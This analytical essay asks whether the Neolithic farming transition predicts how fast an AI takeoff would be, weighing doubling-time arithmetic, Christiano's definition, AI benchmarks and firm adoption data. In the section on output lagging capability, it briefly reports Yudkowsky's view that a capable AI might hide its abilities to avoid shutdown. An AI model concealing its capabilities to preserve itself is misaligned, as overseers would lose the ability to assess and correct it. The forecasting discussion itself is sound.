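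The answer affects how much warning people would get. Astral Codex Ten explains that in a gradual takeoff, AI would visibly transform the economy before it became powerful enough to threaten everyone, so researchers could learn from weaker systems and governments would have time to act. In a sudden takeoff, researchers would have to work out how to control very powerful AI before any existed to experiment on.

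### Sudden compared with what?

The best case for the precedent compares the transition with the economy that came before it. In Hanson's fit, the forager economy doubled every 224,000 years, and the change to farming took about 2,400 years. A forecaster in 10,000 BCE who extrapolated the forager rate would have expected world population to grow by about 3 percent over the next 10,000 years. In McEvedy and Jones's estimates, it grew more than 40-fold. Even if those estimates are off by a factor of five, the forecast would have been far too low.

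But the forager doubling time is doubtful. Hanson's series starts two million years ago, and counting the foraging economy from about 200,000 BCE instead would make its doubling time roughly a tenth as long. Foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew at about 0.04 percent a year, doubling every 1,700 years. For each of these doubling times, the table divides the length of the farming transition by the doubling time, then multiplies the result by 20 years, about how long today's economy takes to double. The 2,400-year transition comes from Hanson's curve. The 5,500-year one runs from the first cultivation on the Euphrates to about 4000 BCE, when farming reached Britain and millet and rice were becoming staples in China.

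| Forager doubling time | If the transition took 2,400 years | If it took 5,500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 224,000 years | 1% of a doubling time, or 3 months today | 2.5%, or 6 months |
| 22,400 years | 11%, or 2 years | 25%, or 5 years |
| 1,700 years | 140%, or 28 years | 320%, or 64 years |

Extrapolating from the same event therefore gives an AI transition of three months to 64 years. Most of that range comes from the forager doubling time, which nobody has measured for the world as a whole.

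It is also unclear why a transition should take a fixed share of the old economy's doubling time. An Astral Codex Ten post does similar arithmetic with evolution. Humans evolved from chimp-like ancestors in about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The post calls this a "very very unlikely and forced comparison". The objection also applies to farming, since slow growth among foragers did not make wheat change faster.

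The comparison with forager growth does support the more modest claim that a long period of steady growth is weak evidence that steady growth will continue. Someone who dismisses a large AI-driven acceleration because growth has been steady for a century makes the same mistake as the forecaster in 10,000 BCE. But that mistake doesn't show that the change was sudden, because the forecast would have been just as wrong if the rise had been spread over five thousand years.

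### Christiano's definition and a check against history

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff avoids some of this trouble by comparing one doubling with another. World output must double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3.5 percent now, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

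Bostrom's categories use calendar time instead. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Christiano expects AI that could produce, say, 50 percent growth a year to arrive years before AI that could produce 100 percent.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tests whether anything faster than a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. For each date in a table of past world output, it calculates how long output had taken to double, then checks whether an earlier doubling, completed before that one began, had taken at most four times as long. Two doublings, both after farming began, had no such predecessor, but every later one did, including those of the Industrial Revolution.

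The clearer exception is the period from 4000 to 3000 BCE, when output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. The other is the period from 10,000 to 4000 BCE, when output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The evidence for the second is thinner. Daniel Kokotajlo, the study's corresponding author, notes that output in the table grew by $0.6 billion over the last 15,000 years before farming. At that rate, the $1.8 billion of growth needed to double output would have taken about 45,000 years.

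The rule nearly failed much later, when output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. It technically held because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output had fallen between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth may have been recovery.

The table of past output comes from Wikipedia, which took most of its early figures from DeLong, who relied on McEvedy and Jones's guesses about prehistoric population. Small changes to those guesses can remove both exceptions. Suppose that population doubled over the 22,400 years before 10,000 BCE, as the ice-age growth rate in Kremer's list implies, then rose from 4 million to 8 million by 4400 BCE and to 16 million by 3000 BCE. These three doublings take 22,400, 5,600 and 1,400 years, each a quarter as long as the one before, so the path just satisfies Christiano's rule. Between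 10,000 and 3000 BCE it never differs by more than a factor of 1.5 from the figures of McEvedy and Jones, who claimed to be right only to within a factor of ten.

We therefore can't tell whether the pattern broke. The early farming period is the most plausible place for a break, since even this hand-made path only narrowly avoids one. But a break would not mean that farming took people by surprise. Villagers on the Euphrates were cultivating cereals more than 5,000 years before 4000 BCE, and anyone able to see the whole region would have noticed farming villages multiplying long before world output changed much.

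With AI, too, economic output may lag behind capability. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky gives two reasons. Regulators could keep useful but imperfect AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, and a capable system might hide its abilities to avoid being shut down. In either case, AI would at first add little to output even if the technology were improving smoothly, and the eventual acceleration would look sudden.

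*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* goes further and argues that people could lose control of the outcome before growth speeds up. Readers discussing the post compared this with the years before 1700, when an observer could have dismissed faster growth as noise or recovery from earlier losses. One suggested a modern version in which a pandemic depresses output, the economy then doubles in seven years, and economists could reasonably call this catch-up growth until about the fifth year.

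### Found food, made food and automated output

Christiano sees an a priori reason to expect a discontinuity in only one past transition, when people began to produce more food than they found. He adds that better tools also helped people find food, which makes the change less clear-cut.

He has applied the same reasoning to AI. If an automated part of the economy doubles every one to two years, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth when it reaches a tenth of total output, and about 10 a year or two later. He considers this scenario plausible but unlikely to produce a fast takeoff by his definition.

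Treating output as the sum of an automated part and everything else shows how fast the automated part would have to grow. Let the rest of the economy grow by 3 percent a year, let automated output multiply by *m* each year, and let *A* be the size of the automated part relative to the rest. Total output doubles over the next year if

(1.03 + *Am*) / (1 + *A*) = 2, so *A* = 0.97 / (*m* − 2)

Over the previous four years, total output has grown by a factor of

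(1 + *A*) / (1.03^(−4) + *A*/*m*^4)

This factor equals 2 when *m* is about 3.2, which means automated output doubles about every seven months. If automated output doubles more slowly than that, a four-year doubling comes first and the takeoff is slow. If it takes longer than a year to double, total output never doubles within a single year. Christiano's figures are therefore well inside the slow range, and a fast takeoff would require automated output to grow two or three times as fast as he supposes.

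The calculation assumes that automated output simply adds to all other output. That was roughly true of early farming, because a bowl of wheat could replace a bowl of acorns. It is much less clear that this holds for AI. A hospital needs nurses as well as diagnoses, so cheaper diagnoses raise its output only until it runs short of nurses.

*Explosive growth from substitution* identifies this as the main uncertainty. Land became less important as a limit on production during the Industrial Revolution, but labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s so far. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland, so the economy could still depend on it in other sectors, or to produce AI itself. In *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, a chapter from a book he published online in 2025, Jason Crawford writes that if this dependence ended, output would depend only on technology and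 capital, both of which could grow without waiting for more people to be born.

### Two transitions as a sample

Even a well-understood farming transition would be only one case, and an online exchange about growth modes shows how little a forecaster can learn from so few cases. One participant treated foraging, farming and industry as separate phases. The participant took from Hanson's work that output doubled 8.9 times during foraging and about 7.5 times during farming, the two completed phases, then asked how many doublings the industrial phase would last, given that it has already had at least 10.

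The forecast depends mostly on the assumed distribution of phase lengths. An exponential distribution, in which very long phases are rare, gives a 29 percent chance that the present phase ends within five more doublings, or about a century. A Pareto distribution, which makes very long phases more likely, lowers the chance to 10 percent. The median number of doublings still to come is about 11 with the exponential and about 175 with the Pareto. The forecaster reasonably preferred the exponential, since 175 more doublings would multiply output by more than 10^52. That is an argument from physics, and the history of farming and industry contributed almost nothing to the choice.

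The forecaster also proposed that people can see a new phase coming only in the last half of a doubling time, which would be less than ten years today. On that view, a lack of visible signs now is weak evidence about the next century. But for farming, half a doubling time is more than 100,000 years, so under this rule people could have seen farming coming since before our species left Africa.

Critics in the exchange thought that smooth hyperbolic growth explained the Industrial Revolution at least as well as a sharp break did. One pointed to estimates that Britain's economy grew by about 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781, doubling in little more than a century, and by about 2 percent a year after that. Even the earlier rate was far above what was usual for farming societies. The forecaster accepted that these figures counted against a sharp industrial break and conceded that the picture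 was less clear than it had seemed. Another supporter of hyperbolic growth agreed that the change from foraging to farming probably was a clear shift. If both concessions are right, the change to farming is the only clear break of the two.

A sceptic objected that calling the rise of farming and the rise of industry "phases" suggests that one underlying law produced both. They could be separate events that give no reason to expect a third. The forecaster answered that every forecast needs some model, including the forecast that growth will stay as it is. This is a fair defence of using the model, but it's no reason to trust its details.

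Astral Codex Ten's account of the takeoff debate lists farming among Christiano's preferred examples of gradual change, along with chess programs, ships and computers. Yudkowsky's preferred examples of abrupt change include nuclear bombs, Bitcoin, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the evolution of humans. The forecast depends largely on which examples are chosen, so it is more useful to ask what made farming spread slowly or quickly, and whether AI faces the same limits.

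### What limited farming's speed

Farmers could grow only one generation of wheat or barley a year, and on the slower estimates domestication took well over a thousand harvests. AI developers can train and test new models as often as they have the computing power to do so. They also improve their systems on purpose, whereas early farmers probably changed their crops largely without meaning to.

Christiano argues that natural selection rarely rewarded apes for inventing technology, so a small change could suddenly make our ancestors much better at it. Companies, by contrast, he says, look directly for useful improvements and make each easy one as soon as they find it. If he is right, AI should improve much faster than wheat did, but more smoothly than human intelligence did.

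Birth rates set a second limit. Even the fast-growing frontier populations in the wave-of-advance model took about 22 years to double. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* compares human research capacity, which grows by about 5 percent a year, with the number of AI researchers that people could run, which it estimates grows 25-fold each year. It describes the second as growing "over 500 times as quickly", but that figure compares percentage gains over a single year. Human research capacity doubles in about 14 years and the number of AI researchers in about 2.6 months, a ratio of about 66.

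That is still an enormous difference, but it matters only once AI can do most of a researcher's job. Copies also need hardware to run on. Crawford cites an estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips, the kind most AI systems use, doubles every ten months. He calculates that by about 2037 the United States will have computing power equal to 100 human brains for each resident. The supply of chips limits the number of AI workers somewhat as births limited the number of farmers, though far less tightly.

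Farmers carried seed and drove animals overland, and farming crossed Europe at about a kilometre a year. A software company can offer a new model to customers on every continent on the day it is released. Data centres, power stations and robots spread more slowly because people have to build them in particular places.

Early farmers could not write anything down. When people abandoned most of the villages on the middle Euphrates around 8250 BCE, much of what they knew about growing cereals may have been lost. If people cultivated cereals at Ohalo II, nobody seems to have continued the practice. AI developers, by contrast, can copy a trained model exactly, and Crawford expects that a mistake corrected in training will stay corrected in every copy.

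Other limits on the spread of farming do have counterparts in AI. By Bowles's estimates, farmers got fewer calories per hour of work than foragers, which helps explain why people mixed farming and foraging for so long. A firm whose staff already do a job well may likewise have little reason to give it to a system that needs constant checking. Farming also ran into new problems as it spread. Wheat and barley grew poorly in cold, wet conditions, and farming stopped short of the Baltic coast for a thousand years. Similarly, an AI system that writes good software may be of little use in a courtroom, where the rules, the data and the consequences of mistakes are different.

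Crawford puts most weight on this kind of adaptation. He argues that every transition begins in the earlier age and has to rely on that age's technology, so the AI transition can go only as fast as people adapt AI to each task and reorganise their work around it. He expects AI to take decades to transform most sectors of the economy. He made the same guess earlier in Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, noting that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries.

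The European evidence fits this argument only in part. Farming spread there mainly because farmers multiplied and settled new land. Foragers learned little from them, so the speed of the spread did not depend mainly on how quickly foragers learned.

An AI economy could conceivably spread in the same way, with new automated firms outgrowing existing ones that were slow to change. The speed at which existing firms adapt would then be a poor guide to the pace of the transition. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* imagines an extreme version, in which ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and double their numbers each year. They reach ten million by 2065, then double every six months to reach ten trillion by 2075. No existing workers or regulators slow them down because nobody lives on Ceres. The scenario is deliberately far-fetched,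 but it isolates what made farming's spread across Europe hard for foragers to resist, which is that the newcomers could multiply without the existing population changing how it lived.

### Fast models, slower firms

AI is improving much faster than firms are adopting it. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Faster, Please!'s *The pause before the gale* reported that this length was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of about four months, using tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

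These numbers probably overstate how quickly AI becomes useful at work. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) notes that GPT-5 could do tasks of more than two hours at 50 percent reliability, but only 26-minute tasks at 80 percent. The doubling time is about the same at either level, so requiring higher reliability delays the trend more than it slows it. Models also tend to do better on well-defined tasks with clear measures of success than on ordinary work, where the instructions are vague and much of the relevant information is in people's heads.

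Firms are adopting AI more gradually. The share of US firms using it rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, measured by the same Census question. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026) both discuss the survey. At a four-month doubling time, the length of task that AI could handle quadrupled in eight months. If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at the recent rate, the share will reach 90 percent in about nine years.

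Two survey results can't establish a trend, and a firm that uses AI for one minor task counts the same in the figure as a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI. Large firms are moving faster. McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

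The Neolithic had the same gap between having a technology and depending on it. But adoption that starts slowly can finish quickly. In Belize, maize was a minor food for thousands of years, then became a staple within several centuries. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* predicts something similar for AI. It describes large jumps in technology as rare, but says uptake can still be swift, and feel sudden, once a technology becomes good enough.

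If AI became able to do nearly all human work within a few years, weaker systems might not have time to spread widely enough to double output in four years. A one-year doubling could then come first, which would make the takeoff fast by Christiano's definition. Slow adoption now is therefore compatible with a fast takeoff later, though people usually take it as a sign of a slow one. Some forecasters expect a fast takeoff because they expect short timelines, while others think a slow one has already begun.

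### What recent writers take from farming

Many recent writers mention farming mainly to convey how important AI will be. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) presents AI as the start of a third great transformation, after one that freed people from food scarcity around 10,000 BCE and another that freed them from much physical toil. In *How Big Is AI?* (June 2026), Jakob Nielsen calls AI the fourth great economic revolution because he also counts the first tools. Neither ranking depends on how long farming took to develop. *Closer to Language than Steam* also describes farming too favourably, since many early farmers seem to have eaten less well than foragers.

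Second Thoughts argues that early farming had little effect until it gave people more food than hunting and gathering could. It argues that AI may be approaching a similar threshold by becoming the first technology able to adapt to new tasks faster than people can. It says AI could reach that threshold within decades, but rejects predictions of massive change in the next few years.

The idea of a threshold has some support, since people came to rely on maize and millet only as the crops improved. But farming could displace foraging without producing more food per hour of work, because it fed more people on the same land. An automated company might likewise displace better-run competitors without matching the quality of their work, if it could expand cheaply enough.

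Farming is also cited as a precedent for slow change. In *History Lessons for the AI Revolution*, an essay from April 2026, Elizabeth Urban draws the lesson that "these things take time" from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. She counts about 75 years of AI so far, starting with Alan Turing's papers of 1948 and 1950, and concludes that people are still in the middle of the change and can shape it. Her conclusion depends on the starting date she chose. Counting from the first widely used chatbots would make the AI revolution only a few years old, much as counting from the first cultivation at Ohalo II would add more than ten thousand years to the agricultural revolution.

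Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also expect transformative effects to take decades, according to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of a company that aims to automate all work, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast's 2025 episode *AGI is still 30 years away* that they expected human-level AI no earlier than about 2045. They found a runaway cycle of AI improving itself implausible, but they expected explosive economic growth, which the podcast summarised as an economy that doubles every year. On their view, AI could bring a new growth mode after a long and gradual approach, so someone can accept that AI will transform growth as farming did without concluding that it will do so suddenly.

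*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay from 2026, uses farming to forecast the harm AI might do rather than the speed of its takeoff. It argues that farming caused roughly ten thousand years of worse health and shorter lives before its benefits reached most people, and that industry caused about a century of harm. If the harmful period shrinks by the same proportion again, AI's might last about a year but could be far more intense. The essay gives 2-to-1 odds that, if superintelligent AI has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for some period along the way.

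The essay concedes that two cases are a tiny sample and that the arrival of a more intelligent species might be a better comparison than earlier technologies. The ten-thousand-year figure is also too neat, since diets near Lake Titicaca barely changed when people took up farming. But the argument doesn't depend on the rise of farming having been abrupt. A transition that takes generations leaves time for more people to be harmed, and most of the early farmers who ate worse than their ancestors did not live to see any benefits.
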